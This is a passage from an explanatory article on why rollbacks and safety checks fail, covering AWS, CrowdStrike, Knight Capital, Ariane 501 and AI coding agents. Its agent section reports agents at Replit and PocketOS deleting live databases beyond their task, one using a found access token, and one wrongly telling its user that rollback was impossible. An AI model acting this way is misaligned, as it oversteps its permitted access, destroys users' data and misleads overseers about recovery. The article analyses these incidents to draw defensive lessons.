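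| 5:28 a.m. | AWS's server rental service, EC2, can start new servers again, with limits |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 is back to normal |

The engineers had practiced for the enactors stalling, but many of their recovery tools needed a working enactor. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but it got lost among hundreds of others.

The exact restoration of a DNS entry at 2:25 a.m. did not end EC2's problems, because EC2 had a backlog it could not clear by itself. EC2 keeps a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes using DynamoDB. During the outage the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB returned, EC2 had to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., engineers began limiting new requests and restarting the lease managers a few at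 a time.

AWS turned off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault, and the corrected version was running in every region by October 28. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load-balancing service can remove at once, because faulty health checks had taken working machines out of service on the morning of the outage. For EC2, it announced a test of the recovery process and better control of requests when queues grow long.

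After the outage, the DynamoDB team wrote a formal model of the system in TLA+, a language for describing every state a system can reach. The original design was correct, but the code had diverged from it in small details over the years. Howard concluded that a formal model at the start would not necessarily have prevented the outage. The team therefore used an AI assistant to compare the model with the production code, and found the differences that had caused the fault, along with some that were only simplifications in the model.

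### CrowdStrike: a checker with the wrong model of the executor

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers against attacks, and on Windows part of it runs inside the kernel. Between full releases, the company sends out small files with new patterns to look for, after a program called the Content Validator checks them. On July 19, 2024, a file that had passed this check crashed the Windows computers that used it.

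CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the Windows crashes to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this type of pattern listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The validator used the definition, so it accepted a pattern for the 21st input. When the program that interprets the patterns tried to read a 21st value on a customer's computer, it read past the end of the list. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed.

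The mismatch had existed since February. It stayed hidden because every test used a *wildcard*, a pattern that accepts any value, for the 21st input, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. Four earlier updates also had a wildcard there and worked as expected. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those updates, a stress test in March and trust in the validator as the company's reasons for releasing the new file. But the updates and the stress test had used only wildcards for the 21st input, so they provided no evidence about a file that needed its value.

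Checking the list's length just before each read would have prevented the crash. The interpreter did not do this until CrowdStrike added the check on July 25.

The company tested its full software releases extensively and shipped them in stages. Customers could stay one or two versions behind, and each new version passed Microsoft's certification tests. Those tests used the pattern files current at the time, so the certification did not cover later files. The company also did not release pattern files in stages.

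CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. The withdrawal protected computers that had been offline during those 78 minutes, but computers that had received the file had already stored it on disk. Falcon's kernel driver loads early when Windows starts, to catch malicious software that also starts early. A crashed computer could therefore load the bad file and crash again before it could download the correction. Someone then had to start the computer without the driver and delete the file. If each repair takes 15 minutes, repairing 10,000 computers takes 2,500 hours of work. By July 29, ten days later, the number of Windows installations of Falcon online was back to about 99 percent of what it was before the update.

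For this kind of fault, the computer has to be able to return to the old version by itself, without a network connection. NETCONF's confirmed commit works this way. A security program could do the same by keeping its previous pattern file and using it at the next start if the new one had not completed a trial period.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made its build tools compare the two numbers, and began testing every new file in the interpreter. It also began releasing these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they arrive. A staged release would probably have revealed this fault quickly in the first group of computers, because the crash came the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant type.

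### Knight Capital: undoing the wrong change

Knight Capital was a large American stock broker. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent one or more smaller orders to the exchanges to fill it. Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a new trading program that began on August 1, 2012.

According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had not used since 2003. Knight reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Servers with the new code sent trading orders carrying this flag to the new program, but servers with the old code started Power Peg when they received one.

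Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, the function would send orders without end if anything activated it.

A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the code, and no second person checked the work. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this offered little protection because the orders that would expose a missing installation did not arrive until the program started.

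On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders that activated Power Peg, and the router sent millions of orders in response. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

While the staff looked for the cause, the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. The incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers started Power Peg too, and the losses grew.

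If we assume for simplicity that orders with the flag were spread evenly over the eight servers, one in eight of these orders activated the defective function before the rollback, and all of them did afterwards. The old software had been safe only as long as nobody sent it the flag. To return to a safe state, Knight would also have had to stop or change the incoming orders, or disconnect the router.

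Knight could not withdraw the trades. It had bought about $3.5 billion too much stock and sold about $3.15 billion too much, and it lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions. The SEC's order shows that the rollback made matters worse, but not by how much, because it does not separate the losses before the rollback from those after it.

Knight lacked several simple controls. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, although another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were already filled. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

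US rules also require a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its risk controls comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement in March 2012, but by mistake it said only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The reviews supporting the statement had not considered that the router might malfunction. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

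### Ariane 501: software justified for a different rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke apart on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) attributes the loss to software in the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit was almost the same as the one that had worked well on Ariane 4.

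One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown stopped in its last seconds could resume quickly. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold numbers only up to 32,767. A larger number causes an error. The engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one for horizontal speed, because they considered them physically limited or far enough below the maximum. Protecting all seven would also have used more computing time, and the engineers wanted to keep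 the processor's load below 80 percent.

The reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the value had peaked at 10,000 on Ariane 4, less than a third of the limit. On Ariane 5 it would have reached 50,000, which is over the limit.

Nobody checked the unprotected variables against Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier's tests did not cover it. The simulations of the complete flight used a software model instead of the real unit.

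The error occurred 36.7 seconds into the launch sequence. The software detected it and, as its specification required for any such error, reported the failure and shut down the processor. The backup unit ran the same software on the same measurements and had failed a moment earlier. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the rocket broke up.

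A backup of this kind protects against random hardware faults. If each unit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of such a fault during a flight, both fail in 1 flight in a million. The second unit does not protect against a design error that stops every unit that receives a certain value. Restarting would not have helped either, because the unit could not work out the rocket's orientation again in flight.

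The board recommended turning off the alignment function at lift-off and never letting a sensor stop sending its best available data. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and identifying every hidden assumption the software makes about the values it receives. It said reviewers should examine the substance of an argument rather than confirm that somebody had done a verification. The engineers had an argument for leaving the variable unprotected, but the code did not mention it, and outsiders would have struggled to find it among the project's many documents.

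### Databases deleted by coding agents

No official investigation of comparable depth covers a case in which an AI agent deleted a company's database. Accounts of the best-known cases rely on statements by the customer and the service provider.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose service lets people build software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which instructed the planner not to change anything but did not limit the executor. The agent could still make changes, and Replit at the time used the same database for previews, tests and live operation, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

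The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but in posts that LatestLY reproduces, he reported that the rollback had worked. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's own site, the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so its statement was not evidence of whether backups existed. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and announcing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

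A case from April 2026 is documented in more technical detail because the hosting company, Railway, published an account of it, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Railway's account, the agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deleting a storage volume would help. It found an access token on the user's computer and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database.

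The command was valid. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway checked who was making the request, but could not tell from that whether the deletion was part of the task.

A volume deleted through Railway's website could be recovered for 48 hours, but the API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Labelling the operation "delete volume" as "restorable" would therefore have been accurate only for deletions made through the website.

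According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the founder of PocketOS reported that the same call had also deleted all the backups of the volume, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes how PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy and rebuilt later records by hand. But Railway recovered the data from copies it kept at another site in case of a disaster at a data center, as Tom's Hardware also reports. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface, and now delays the deletion of backups as well.

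Both customers first believed that their data was lost, and both got it back. But Antipov (2026) reports, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test database, and the backups saved only part of the data. A list of backups on a screen, or an agent's description of them, is weak evidence of whether data can be recovered. Before a failure, operators can check what they would get back by restoring a backup to a separate machine and comparing it with the original.

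Isolation can also be an untested assumption. In 2026, AI agents under test reached real organizations' systems because their test environments were misconfigured.

### How the failures compare

| Case | What had passed a check | What differed in reality | Effect of the attempted recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The plan was newer than the last one applied | A newer plan had become active in the meantime | The rollback record blocked all new plans until people intervened |
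| CrowdStrike | The file matched a definition with 21 inputs | The software supplied 20 | Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had stored it |
| Knight Capital | Orders had passed controls before reaching the router | One server still had the old code | Removing the new code spread the fault to seven more servers |
| Ariane 501 | The value could not get too large on Ariane 4 | Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast | The backup had failed in the same way, and a restart was impossible |
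| Replit | None known; the agent had an instruction to change nothing | The agent could still change the live database | The rollback worked, although the agent had ruled it out |
| PocketOS | The access token was valid | The deletion had nothing to do with the task | Railway restored the data from copies the customer could not see |

At AWS, the enactor's check was correct when it was made but later became outdated. CrowdStrike's validator relied on a wrong model of the company's own software, and the engineers' analysis for Ariane relied on a wrong model of the rocket's flight. Knight's eighth server was not running the software the firm thought it had installed. Better reasoning from the same assumptions would not have helped in any of these cases.

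Recovery also tended to depend on whatever had failed. AWS's tools needed a working enactor, CrowdStrike's correction needed a computer that could start, and Ariane's backup needed the software that had just stopped. Railway's offsite copies survived because the deletion command did not reach them. Engineers planning a rollback can check whether the fault they are preparing for would disable any component the rollback uses.

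In all four officially investigated incidents, a simple test at the moment of action could have detected the problem. AWS could have compared plan versions again, CrowdStrike could have checked the length of a list, and Knight could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Ariane's software detected the error, but the rocket was lost because the specification required the inertial reference unit to stop. Stopping would have been right for Knight's router, but an inertial reference unit has to keep sending data during flight.

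### Why investigations do not give rates

Suppose 1,000 companies check once whether a plan is current and then apply it without checking again, and five of them have an outage as a result. All five outage reports will describe an outdated check, but 0.5 percent of the companies with this design had an outage. Readers can't calculate that rate from the reports alone, because the reports don't cover the other 995 companies.

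Accident and outage investigations also leave out the checks that worked. The Ariane board noted that reviews in a program of that size deal with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", and its report describes one that the reviews missed. Counting only such cases would make reviews look useless, even if they had caught nearly everything.

Published cases make rollback look less reliable than it probably is. Regulators and companies publish long reports on failures that cost a great deal or affect many people, but they rarely report a rollback that works after two minutes.

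Some claims about what would have prevented a failure have better evidence than others. The Ariane board's claims are unusually well supported because engineers reproduced the failure after the accident by running the software with the real trajectory. The SEC's view that a second technician could have found the missed server is plausible, but nobody can test it, and a second technician might have missed the server too.

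Who wrote each report also matters. AWS, CrowdStrike and Railway investigated themselves, so they had the best access to the facts but also a stake in how they were presented. Knight agreed to the SEC's order in a settlement, without admitting or denying most of its findings. The Ariane board was the most independent, with members from outside the project.

Early accounts may also be wrong about the outcome. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss", but Railway later recovered the data. A count of permanent losses based on such entries would wrongly include this one.

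Companies could get some of the missing numbers from their own logs. AWS, for example, could count how often an enactor replaced a newer plan with an older one, including cases that the next plan corrected before anyone noticed. Dividing that count by the total number of plan updates would give the rate of this error, and the share of these errors that led to an outage would indicate how well the other safeguards worked.
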